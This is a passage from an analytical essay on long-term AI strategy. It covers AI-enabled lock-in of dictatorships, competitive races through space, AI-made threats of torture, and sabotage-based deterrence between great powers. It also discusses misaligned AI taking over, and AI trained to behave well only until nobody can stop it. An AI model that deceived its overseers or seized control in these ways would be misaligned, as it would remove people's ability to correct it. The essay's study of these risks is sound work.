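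Many dictatorships end when the dictator dies, but a digital ruler would not have to age, and medicine might one day keep a biological ruler from aging too. A ruler could also leave decisions to AI systems with fixed goals. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that these systems have no natural lifespan, and that their owner could copy them, or restore an earlier version if their goals drifted.

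Computers can also preserve instructions far more reliably than books or heirs. Suppose a regime keeps several copies of its founding rules, and each year every copy has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place. If the regime compares five copies each year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, the chance that most copies are wrong in that place in a given year is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, it is about one in two billion. This assumes the errors are independent. Correcting the copies protects only the text, and AI systems could still interpret the same words differently in new circumstances.

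Dictators also depend on people who can refuse to obey. Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule in Romania collapsed in December 1989 when the army changed sides. Obedient AI could replace soldiers and police, as well as the workers whose strikes and taxes give them some power over a government. A ruler with this AI could withstand a revolt that would bring down any government today.

Foreign countries are another threat to a dictatorship, because they can invade it, shelter its opponents or show its people a better life. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a worldwide totalitarian state would face none of these threats. It could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make it safer, because "Avoid all change" is a much easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

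*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, covers how long such a regime could last. They argue that AI systems could preserve a detailed statement of values without loss, and could run an institution that pursued those values until some outside force stopped it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Two evenly matched coalitions couldn't do this for the whole world while still fighting, since neither would have most of the power. But each could entrench its own rule at home, and pressure from the other might then be the only thing that could force it to change.

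Karnofsky's treatment of lock-in is much less thorough. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it. He also mentioned a critique on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson has argued elsewhere that legal systems, software and firms seem to decay much as organisms do, and that a world government without competitors might decay too. Restoring an earlier version would repair some kinds of decay, but not a flaw in the original rules that took a thousand years to appear.

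A ruler might also not want to lock anything in. Someone who lives for a million years has a long time to get bored or change their mind. They could use the technology to prevent such changes, but they wouldn't have to. The danger of lock-in is greatest with rulers who distrust their future selves, or who share power with others and want to make sure that none of them can back out.

### Selection for haste

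A contest could also end badly without a tyrant. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a possible example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same area of land could support more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everybody became a farmer, although no one had chosen this for humanity.

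In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined two possible results of competition between minds that people can copy and edit. The minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy is enormously productive but nobody in it is conscious. Or they might remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy. People like music, jokes and games partly because these once helped their ancestors find mates and allies. If these pastimes stopped being useful, minds that spent time on them would lose ground to minds that only worked.

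Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could reliably control this process. But Assadi warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of global tyranny. So a singleton set up to protect everything people enjoy could become the permanent regime that the contest's losers feared.

Hanson worked out the most detailed version of the problem for space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who travel between "oases" such as stars. A small "seed" lands at an oasis, builds a colony and sends out more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so the first to arrive keeps them. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, if the oases ahead are still empty, is

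G = (R − F) / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered, F is the amount it uses for launching equipment, C is the amount it uses for each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive the journey. If R is 1,100, F is 100, C is 1 and A is 100, the colony sends 1,000 seeds and ten survive.

Ten surviving seeds are more than the colony needs to keep its line going. Some of its descendants could launch their seeds earlier or send them faster, accept that fewer will survive, and pull ahead. Others could then overtake them in the same way. At the front, this continues until G falls to one, so that each colony uses nearly everything it has and only one seed survives on average. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up and leave resources unused. The race therefore wastes the resources of the cosmic commons, because colonists either use them for a little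 more speed or abandon them.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described life at the colonization front as hard and without luxuries, though he thought the colonists could still find value and happiness in it. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants. One assumption is that the colonists don't coordinate. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, a richer and more advanced centre can catch any group that sets off on its own. Once growth slows and enough different groups are far away, nobody can restrain them. Rival coalitions would find it hard to agree on restraint before then.

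Shulman answered that a civilisation with good values could copy the strategy of one that only wants to expand. It could race to the most distant galaxies within reach and wait until it had claimed them to start creating happy lives. Its probes would need an extra instruction to stop racing one day, which might use a billionth of their storage and slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and accidents along the way would matter far more. These figures are illustrative, but even a penalty a million times larger would slow the probes by only 0.0001%.

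The race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. If the supply were endless, even a tiny penalty would eventually be fatal. Shulman also noted that probes can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes them much less likely than living things to mutate into pure racers.

The same reasoning applies to industrial growth. Suppose two coalitions start out equal, and one reinvests all its output and doubles in size every year. The other spends 5% of its output on making lives better and reinvests the rest, so it grows 95% as fast. The table shows how many times larger the first coalition becomes.

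| Share the second coalition spends on welfare | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 55 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 2,048 |

Fifty-five doublings are enough to turn one square kilometre of solar collectors into a complete Dyson swarm. Devoting 1% of its output to welfare throughout slows the second coalition only slightly, though devoting 20% would be ruinous if the two coalitions were competing for the same territory. But the second coalition could instead devote nothing to welfare for 55 years, keep pace throughout, and then devote nearly all its output to it. If it could use its star for a billion years, the wait would take up about one part in 18 million of that time.

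The people who live through the 55 years would suffer for this patience. A coalition can postpone building concert halls, but it has to decide during those years whether to mistreat its workers. Its values might also change. Suppose that, to keep up, it copies the workers who care least about anything except work. After the race, those workers and their copies would vastly outnumber the people who had planned to stop, and might see no reason to. Error correction can't prevent this, because the coalition would have chosen the change itself.

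Patience also works only if the race ends. If an attacker can always take a star system from a defender who relaxes, the patient coalition can never safely stop competing. Assadi therefore treats a strong advantage for defence as one of three conditions that could save humanity from an evolutionary future, along with a world government and strong coordination between several powers. If none of them holds, Assadi finds it hard to see what would stop competition from deciding the future. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination also fails in that case, and a 50% chance that defence isn't strong enough either. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), provided humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers.

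Modern life may make this danger look smaller than it is. Countries now do many things that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more than dirtier fuels, and they survive. One reason may be that technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out what is inefficient at each stage. Once there was little left to invent, a practice that gave an advantage could keep giving it for millions of years. But Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be bad. Today's world is also largely a product of competition, and it contains many good things.

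### Destruction and standing defences

War could kill everybody, or destroy so much that survivors would take centuries to recover. In his Hardscrapple essay, Hanson assumed that taking over an inhabited oasis would usually use more resources than it was worth, but that attackers might still have enough resources for weapons that could destroy one from far away. A war might therefore ruin star systems that weren't worth capturing.

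In Nautilus, Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of war without a common ruler "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay a flourishing future in space. The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful settlers would become enemies. In adversarial technological maturity, the coalitions are already enemies when they set out, so doubts about how hostility would begin are less reassuring.

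Peace could also require heavy spending on defence. Suppose, for illustration, that a fortified star system could hold off an equal rival by spending a fifth of its output on defence. Holding off two such rivals attacking together would take two fifths. With six equal coalitions, each would have to spend its entire output to be safe from the other five. No one would do that, so each would rely partly on its enemies' distrust of one another and would have to keep watching for new alliances.

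Losing a fifth of all output forever would be a vast waste, but the other four fifths could still support far more good lives than have ever existed. A coalition might also burn its remaining fuel early for fear that a rival would seize it. Saving the fuel for trillions of years could let the coalition run many more digital minds on it, because the universe is slowly cooling and computers need less energy when they are colder.

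### Deliberate suffering

The worst results would come from people who want others to suffer. Karnofsky mentioned this possibility in his Cold Takes essay but didn't explain how a contest would produce it. The simplest way is for a cruel leader to win. Contests reward ruthlessness to some extent, so the winners might be crueller than the average leader, and they could create as many digital people to victimize as their computers could run.

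Threats could also cause suffering that no one wanted. Suppose a coalition tells its rival to give up an asteroid belt or it will create a million copies of the rival's citizens and torture them. The coalition would gain nothing by carrying out the threat after the rival refused, so the rival might not believe it. To make the threat believable, the coalition could build AI that is certain to carry it out. To avoid inviting many more such demands, the rival could build AI that is certain to refuse. If both did this before learning what the other had done, the coalition's AI would torture the copies.

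This depends on AI systems being able to commit themselves and prove that they have. Assadi discusses whether AI systems could modify themselves to keep promises and threats, and show each other their code as proof, but isn't convinced. Systems like today's may find their own workings almost as hard to understand as people find their brains. The ability to commit makes threats dangerous, but with good proof it would also make peaceful bargains easier to keep, which could remove much of the reason for conflict. The greatest danger might come when coalitions can commit themselves but can't yet verify each other's commitments.

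In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) warns that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering. A unified government might run detailed simulations of wild animals, or entertainments full of digital characters who really feel pain, because few voters minded. Competition adds threats and revenge as causes of suffering, and it leaves less room for the laws and charity that might prevent it.

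### How these results compare with misaligned AI

Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as worse than a hostile contest. The best argument for this ranking is that human winners, or digital ones who resemble humans, would probably want some of the things that other people value. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If a selfish dictator kept 99.9% of them, everyone else would still have at least 100 million, while an AI with goals unrelated to human life might leave them nothing.

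The comparison between misaligned AI and a human tyrant is less clear if the AI isn't entirely indifferent to people. Forethought describes an AI that cares a little about humanity and takes over without violence. It might leave people a flourishing, self-governing Earth and use the resources beyond the Solar System itself, perhaps for a happy civilisation of its own. Many people would prefer that to a human tyrant. But misaligned AI could also be horrific, for example if it simulated its enemies to torture them, so, as with a human tyrant, there is no guaranteed limit to how bad the outcome could be.

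A small chance of extreme cruelty can make a hostile contest worse on average than misaligned AI. Suppose misaligned AI produces a future worth zero on average, while a hostile contest has a 99% chance of producing a future worth 30% of the best possible one and a 1% chance of producing a future of deliberate suffering. The contest is then worse on average only if the future of suffering is more than about 30 times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of deliberate suffering is 10%, that threshold falls to 2.7 times. People disagree deeply about how to weigh extreme suffering against happiness, so they could accept the same probabilities and still rank the two dangers differently.

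The two dangers can also occur together. Coalitions that start with obedient AI may keep building more powerful systems during the contest, and a side that fears losing has less time to check whether each new system is obedient. Some of the harm that Karnofsky classed under misaligned AI might therefore begin with a hostile contest.

One clear advantage of a contest over a takeover by a single AI is that several coalitions might survive it. If one of two survivors creates good lives and the other creates nothing of value, an even split of the reachable universe could be half as good as the first having it all, assuming that twice the territory holds twice the value. On that assumption, an even split would be safer for humanity than a war that gave everything to one of them at random, even if the average result was the same.

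Having several survivors would be especially useful if good futures are easy to miss. *Better Futures* treats the value of a civilisation as roughly the product of several factors, so one serious mistake can ruin a society that gets everything else right. If each of ten coalitions independently had a 10% chance of avoiding such mistakes, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded, compared with 10% for a single world regime with the same odds. The expected share of territory that avoids such mistakes would be the same in both cases, but the ten coalitions could learn from one another, and refugees from the worst might have somewhere to go.

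These advantages shrink if the survivors remain hostile. Each would have to keep spending resources on defence, and a cruel coalition could use its victims to extort the others. An even split also wouldn't help the people inside a tyranny that nobody else could reach.

### Criticism of the series

Critics of *The Most Important Century* find its claims about the far future too vague to test. They object that Karnofsky never defines importance in a way that would let anyone compare two centuries, and that he argues that this century is the most important while he is still explaining what that means. He gave a 15% to 30% probability that the claim is true "in one sense or another", but didn't say which sense.

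The critics also think Karnofsky gives too little weight to how unlikely the claim is before considering the evidence. He himself noted that if civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance that any particular century is the most important is less than one in ten million. To raise that to 15%, the evidence would have to be nearly two million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Karnofsky answered that there are already many signs that this isn't an average century, such as economic growth that can't continue for another 80 centuries. His critics reply that he doesn't show how these signs make transformative AI likely to arrive soon.

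One in ten million is probably too low a starting point, since it treats this century as a random draw from all of them. If humanity settles the galaxy, the crucial choices will probably come early, before the settlers spread out. Karnofsky wrote that a view on which settling the galaxy takes 100,000 years is, in the scheme of things, the same as his own. With about a thousand candidate centuries, the starting point would rise to about one in a thousand. But his critics fairly point out that the longer timescale weakens the claim about this century. A hostile contest in the year 50,000 could have all the results described here and still give people today little reason to prepare for it.

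A further objection is that vivid details make a story feel more believable while making it less probable. Permanent tyranny across the galaxy requires that AI automates research, that rivals fight over the results, that one of them wins, that its regime never decays, and that it can spread between stars. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17%. Without the spread between stars, the chance rises to 24%. Even a tyranny that was confined to the Solar System and decayed after 10,000 years would have lasted longer than all of recorded history.

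## When hostile deployment might prevent something worse

If a hostile contest could end in ruin or permanent tyranny, the natural rule is that nobody should start one. Karnofsky comes close to this rule in his Cold Takes essay, where he wrote that, to avoid adversarial technological maturity, people would probably have to refrain from using advanced AI and its products against each other, "unless this ends up necessary to prevent something worse". He put this exception in brackets and didn't say what would be worse, or who would decide that hostile action was necessary.

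Governments that start wars nearly always say they are preventing something worse, but three dangers could plausibly qualify: a rival might be about to release a misaligned AI, a regime might be about to lock in its rule, or somebody might invent a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction. If the people an attack would hit also want to avoid the danger, there may be no need to attack them.

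### A rival about to release misaligned AI

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compared developers of powerful AI to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine could kill them all. Racers may set off a mine if they move too fast, or let someone less careful take the lead if they move too slowly. He hoped that cautious developers would always have enough combined power to stop incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe.

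Most of Karnofsky's proposals are peaceful. Cautious developers could work on making AI safe, demonstrate the dangers to others, make deals or merge to avoid racing, and guard their most dangerous information. Once they had AI they could trust, they could use it to find and fix security holes before a dangerous system exploited them. But he told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that safe AI is not enough, because somebody still has to stop the dangerous systems. He imagined a world much like the present one, where plenty of people are evil but the law-abiding outnumber them and keep them in check.

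The hostile measures are for emergencies. The United States already watches for signs that other countries are building nuclear weapons, and might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes. Karnofsky suggested that governments could treat AI projects similarly if they use huge amounts of computing power and reveal nothing about their safety. If the danger were imminent, governments might have to act drastically on limited information.

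Their information could be poor even if they had good spies. Training that punishes dangerous behaviour may teach an AI to behave well only until nobody can stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Karnofsky also noted that developers will easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than everyone else's. A coalition that made this mistake could attack a rival and then release a misaligned AI of its own.

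However, the rival's leaders don't want a misaligned AI either, since it would take power from them. Good evidence of the danger would give them their own reason to stop. A coalition that wants to attack therefore has to explain why it can't share its evidence, or why the rival would ignore it. It may sometimes have a convincing explanation. For example, leaders who expect to lose everything to an enemy might gamble on an unsafe system, but then the hostility between the coalitions would be partly to blame for the danger.

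### A regime about to lock in its rule

Evidence is much less useful against a regime that wants to rule forever, because its leaders already know what they are doing. Waiting for them to mellow may not work either. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth and power, or after becoming a digital person.

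But it is hard to tell whether a regime has such plans. A coalition might multiply its factories, keep its AI secret and claim asteroids because it wants to rule forever, or only because it wants to be safe from its rival. A cruel dictatorship can't permanently determine the world's future while others hold half the resources, so a rival coalition could wait to see whether the regime came close to having most of the world's power. By then the evidence would be much better, but an attack would be much less likely to succeed.

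A victory would also remove the main outside check on the winner. The coalition that attacked to prevent permanent rule would be in the best position to impose it, and everybody else would have to trust it not to.

### Mass destruction by small groups

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for example from glass, metal and a battery. Banning nuclear physics wouldn't have kept the secret for long, because students would have worked it out and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. This would be a disaster even if very few people wanted mass destruction. If one in a million did, and no punishment could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

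Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

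If the hypothesis is true, one careless state could endanger everybody. Suppose a single release of an engineered disease could kill billions, and one government refuses to monitor its laboratories and citizens. Bostrom wrote that other states would certainly have grounds for complaint. He added that, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose protective measures on the rest of the world in an emergency. He wasn't recommending this, and he said his paper left out weighty arguments against it. But a coalition that wanted to dominate its rivals could still use his argument as a justification.

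The protective measures could be extreme. Bostrom described a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. If the system cost $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. Milder measures might achieve little. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. If a single person could destroy civilisation, 4,000 people who wanted to do so would be nearly as dangerous as 8,000.

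Hardly any government wants its citizens to be able to kill billions, so persuasion is more likely to work in this case than against a regime that wants to rule forever. The hard case is a government that shares the goal but rejects the surveillance, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. A coalition that attacked it would be punishing a country for its freedom, though the attack might be justified.

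Bostrom's paper also gives a reason to avoid hostile deployment. Another vulnerability it describes is a "safe first strike", a technology that lets powerful states cause devastation and gives them strong incentives to do so. Two coalitions that would each gain by attacking first would already be in that position, and if one attacked to prevent devastation, the attack itself could cause it.

### Whether a large civilisation could deal with such dangers safely

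Otto (2023) argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that building one safe AI doesn't prevent extinction, because somebody else can build an unsafe one later. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned AI does something drastic to stop anyone from ever building a dangerous one. His toy example was melting the chips that AI runs on. Otto thought regulation was a better option.

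Shulman replied in a comment on Otto's post that well-aligned AI could protect against later threats without either. If such AI could do research and run industry and security forces, it could develop technology to its limits and use unclaimed resources in space to build an enormous industry. A dangerous AI that appeared later would be hopelessly outmatched, even if it had equally good technology. Great wealth would also pay for defences, such as barriers and sterilisation against engineered diseases, or millions of interceptors and other defences for each nuclear attack. If a discovery could still let a small group destroy everything, the large civilisation would make it first, and could safely enforce a ban if it couldn't negotiate one.

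If Shulman is right, the exception would seldom apply. But his argument depends on how much of the world's research the large civilisation does. Suppose the chance of making a discovery first is proportional to the amount of research. A civilisation that does 1,000 times as much research as a small group will nearly always beat that group. But if there are 1,000 such groups, together they do as much research as the civilisation, and half the time one of them will make the discovery first. Two equal coalitions would also have even chances, and whichever made the discovery first might keep it as a weapon instead of banning it.

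How the civilisation gets so large is also a problem. Shulman acknowledged in the same exchange that such fast growth could soon let a country safely disarm its rivals unless they matched or stopped it. Governments would have to choose between trusting their rivals to hold back and expanding quickly themselves. If they couldn't make a deal, he wrote, "all options would look scary and abrupt". *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that if new weapons could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, defensive AI would have to develop enough of them first to withstand an attack. A coalition that only wanted to defend itself would then be doing much of what Karnofsky feared.

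A reply to Shulman under Otto's post raised the further worry that AI might be able to take over the world before it could build a large industry in space. People would then need protection from dangerous AI before a large civilisation existed to provide it. The exception would matter most during this period, when people would also know little about the threat.

### What an attacker would have to show

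A coalition that invokes the exception should have to meet conditions that others can check. The traditional rules for a just war suggest that the threat must be real, no milder means would work, and the action must have a fair chance of success and do less harm than it prevents. Because a contest could end in permanent rule, the coalition should also have a way to give up the power it gains.

The atomic bomb shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. Bostrom recounts that many scientists justified working on the American bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany would get one first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. The United States then used the bomb on Japanese cities, and the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy had little influence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how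 the physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction to himself, then helped to start Britain's bomb project when war broke out. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that America would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat was well informed and conscientious, but resigning could not undo his contribution to the bomb.

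People can also overlook milder means because seizing power looks more direct. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, discussed people who fear a machine that will seize control of the world and respond by building a harmless one to seize it first. She pointed out that they could instead try to prevent anyone from building such machines. This may fail, but a coalition that hasn't tried it can't say that an attack is its only option.

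Whether an attack has a fair chance of success depends on what happens afterwards. An attack that delays a rival's dangerous AI project by six months is useful if researchers can make the AI safe in that time, or if the delay persuades the rival to negotiate. Otherwise, the same danger returns six months later, and the rival is angrier and better protected.

A dominant coalition's promise to give power back later faces the commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it. The coalition would have to share control from the beginning. For example, it could build its monitoring system to stop working unless several independent countries agree to its use. Bostrom suggested a similar safeguard for mass surveillance. He warned that even an unused system of this kind amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody may eventually use it.

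### How large the threat would have to be

Suppose a threat would cause a loss of 1 if it came true. A hostile action would halve the chance of that loss, but it has a 40% chance of starting a contest that causes a loss of 0.6. If the threat's probability is p, the action reduces the expected loss from the threat by 0.5p and adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from the contest. It therefore lowers the total expected loss only if p is greater than 48%.

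| How much the action reduces the threat's probability | Chance that it starts a contest | Action pays if the threat's probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% |
| 25% | 40% | 96% |
| 20% | 40% | Never pays |

The result also depends on how bad the contest would be. If its harm were rated 1.25 instead of 0.6, perhaps because it might end in deliberately inflicted suffering, halving the threat wouldn't justify a 40% chance of a contest even if the threat were certain.

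The table compares the attack only with doing nothing, so it can make an attack look justified when a better option exists. Suppose a programme of inspections would reduce the threat's probability by 30% and have only a 5% chance of starting a contest. If the threat's probability is 60%, the attack is worth 0.06 on balance and the inspections are worth 0.15. With these numbers, inspections are better than the attack however likely the threat is.

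Misjudging the threat can also lead to large losses. A government that thinks its probability is 60% when it is really 30% will expect to gain 0.06 by attacking, but on average it will lose 0.09. No leader could know these numbers precisely, and the people most frightened of a rival are likely to make the highest estimates.

### When every side can use the exception

Each coalition can sincerely invoke the exception against the other. If one prepares an attack because it fears permanent rule by its rival, its preparations give the rival reason to fear the same thing.

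The exception is more dangerous when both sides accept it. In the example, attacking had a 40% chance of starting a contest that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But suppose the coalition thinks there is already a 25% chance that its rival will start one. If attacking raises the total chance of a contest to 40%, it adds only 15 percentage points. The expected loss from attacking then falls from 0.24 to 0.09, and attacking is worthwhile if the threat's probability exceeds 18% instead of 48%. The rival can reason the same way, so once each side knows that the other accepts the exception, both become more willing to use it, even if nothing else has changed.

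Even well-meaning groups would use it too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several actors can each take some harmful action without the others' consent, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that the action is good, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

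1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each err 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty actors it is about 88%. The real chance could be lower, because governments that rely on the same faulty intelligence tend to make the same mistakes, and five actors who always erred together would act wrongly only 10% of the time. But rival coalitions are also selfish and afraid, which this calculation leaves out. One wrongful attack could also give the others good reasons to fight.

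To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone becomes more reluctant to do so. An actor can imagine that everyone else has considered acting and decided against it, then ask whether it would still go ahead. A group could also take a majority vote. If five members each err independently 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

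Requiring everyone to agree would cause the opposite problem, because a single mistaken veto could block a justified intervention. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If each independently vetoed 10% of justified interventions, together they would block 41% of them. A majority vote avoids this, but only if the losers respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a nation might vote on whether to cool the planet while intending to go ahead whatever the outcome. Two hostile coalitions would expect this of each other, and two voters who disagree cannot form a majority.

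Acting alone is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them. They accept that such dissenters may have done more good than harm overall. But this is a weak defence of a coalition that attacks another, since most of the dissenters people now admire published or invented something, rather than risking a war that might leave nobody able to correct their mistake.

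### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One proposal would use the threat of hostile action to make that action unnecessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build superintelligence alone. If every power expected this, none would dare to race ahead. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Lawfare, introducing an interview with Hendrycks, described the dangers it is meant to prevent as domination by one country and a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so the proposal addresses fears of both a permanent regime and misaligned AI.

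In IAPS's analysis, Oscar Delaney divides the argument into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives about a 70% probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it did, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the whole argument.

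The same numbers imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The sabotage would therefore fail in two of every five cases, and some of those failures could lead to the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

Delaney drew many of his objections from critics at RAND and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. One objection is that China might not expect to lose its power. Its nuclear weapons might deter even a country with superintelligence, and China might think it could catch up quickly by copying or stealing American AI. The United States might also decide that subduing China wasn't worth the trouble, even if it could win. It could try to reassure China by designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts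 to build AI without this safeguard. But Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept these limits.

Another problem is that a country could keep adding computing power in steps too small to provoke anyone, so there would be no obvious point at which to attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever responded. Delaney adds that a saboteur could start with limited cyberattacks, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

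The United States might also refuse to give in. Its leaders could think that China was bluffing, or that a concession would look weak. They might move AI development to protected underground sites or spread it over many places. But the American public probably cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might accept limits on its own AI in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by repeating that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. This prediction about what states will do could be true even if the result were a disaster.

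Deterrence by sabotage better meets the condition about giving power back, because a saboteur delays its rival without gaining control over it, than the condition that the threat be shown to be real, because the attacker would have to act before anybody had built superintelligence. Whether such sabotage would do less harm than it prevented depends mostly on escalation. Delaney writes that people could reasonably disagree about whether this kind of deterrence is desirable, because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve misalignment without more time, and how good a future shared with China would be.

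According to IAPS, people who want the threat to work should favour data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see the work and stop it without missiles. But weaker security would also make theft easier, and Karnofsky warned in his minefield essay that a group that steals a powerful AI could be much less cautious than the one that built it.

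Delaney's analysis concerns unfinished projects. Once a coalition has very advanced AI, it can keep copies in many places and repair damage quickly, so a saboteur might no longer be able to delay it by six months. The threat of sabotage may therefore be most useful for gaining time before adversarial technological maturity begins. Delaney doubts that even this delay would last decades unless each side could verify that the other wasn't secretly building superintelligence.

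## Agreements to divide the gains or to wait

The threat of sabotage makes it dangerous to get ahead, but both sides still want to. An agreement could weaken that motive. Rivals could decide in advance how to divide the gains, so that no one gets a larger share by moving faster, or they could all stop together, so that no one falls behind by stopping.

For either kind of agreement, the parties have to settle the terms before the balance of power shifts, because a coalition that is already far ahead has little reason to bargain. They have to be able to detect cheating while they can still respond to it. The agreement also has to bind whoever becomes strongest, which is again the commitment problem.

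Fast growth makes it much harder to catch cheats in time. Suppose two coalitions agree not to expand, and one secretly builds an industrial complex 1% as large as its open economy. The complex would match the open economy in almost seven years if it doubled every year, but in less than seven months if it doubled every month. By today's standards, governments would be acting quickly if they found the complex, argued about the evidence and agreed on a response within six months, but with monthly doubling the complex would by then be 64% as large as the open economy.

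### Quotas on digital people and regions of space

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky did not specify the details of his quotas on digital people and regions of space, but wrote that some versions would be much more just than others. The details would also determine whether the quotas slowed anyone down.

A limit on the number of digital people would be easy to evade. A single digital person running a thousand times faster than a human brain can do about as much work as a thousand running at human speed, so the quota would have to limit computing power instead. It would also have to cover AI systems that nobody regards as people, because otherwise a coalition could get around the quota by filling its data centres with obedient AI.

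The parties would then have to agree on a basis for the shares. India has about 18% of the world's people and 4% of its output, while the United States has about 4% of the people and 25% of the output. India would therefore get more than four times as much as the United States if shares were based on population, but only about a sixth as much if they were based on output. If digital copies counted as people, a coalition could enlarge its population-based share by copying its citizens. The agreement could prevent this by counting only people alive on a certain date, but then billions of digital people created later might have to live with a division they had no say in.

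Dividing space by region raises a different problem, because nearly all the energy in the Solar System comes from the Sun. If one coalition got the inner planets and the other the outer ones, the first could block the second's sunlight with its collectors. Dividing the sunlight instead would be safer, though it would require rules about who may build in which orbit.

### A certain share or a gamble on everything

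Even a country that expects to win has a reason to accept a deal. Forethought argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the country 80% of the pie on average, so the argument depends on extra resources being worth less to a country that already has plenty.

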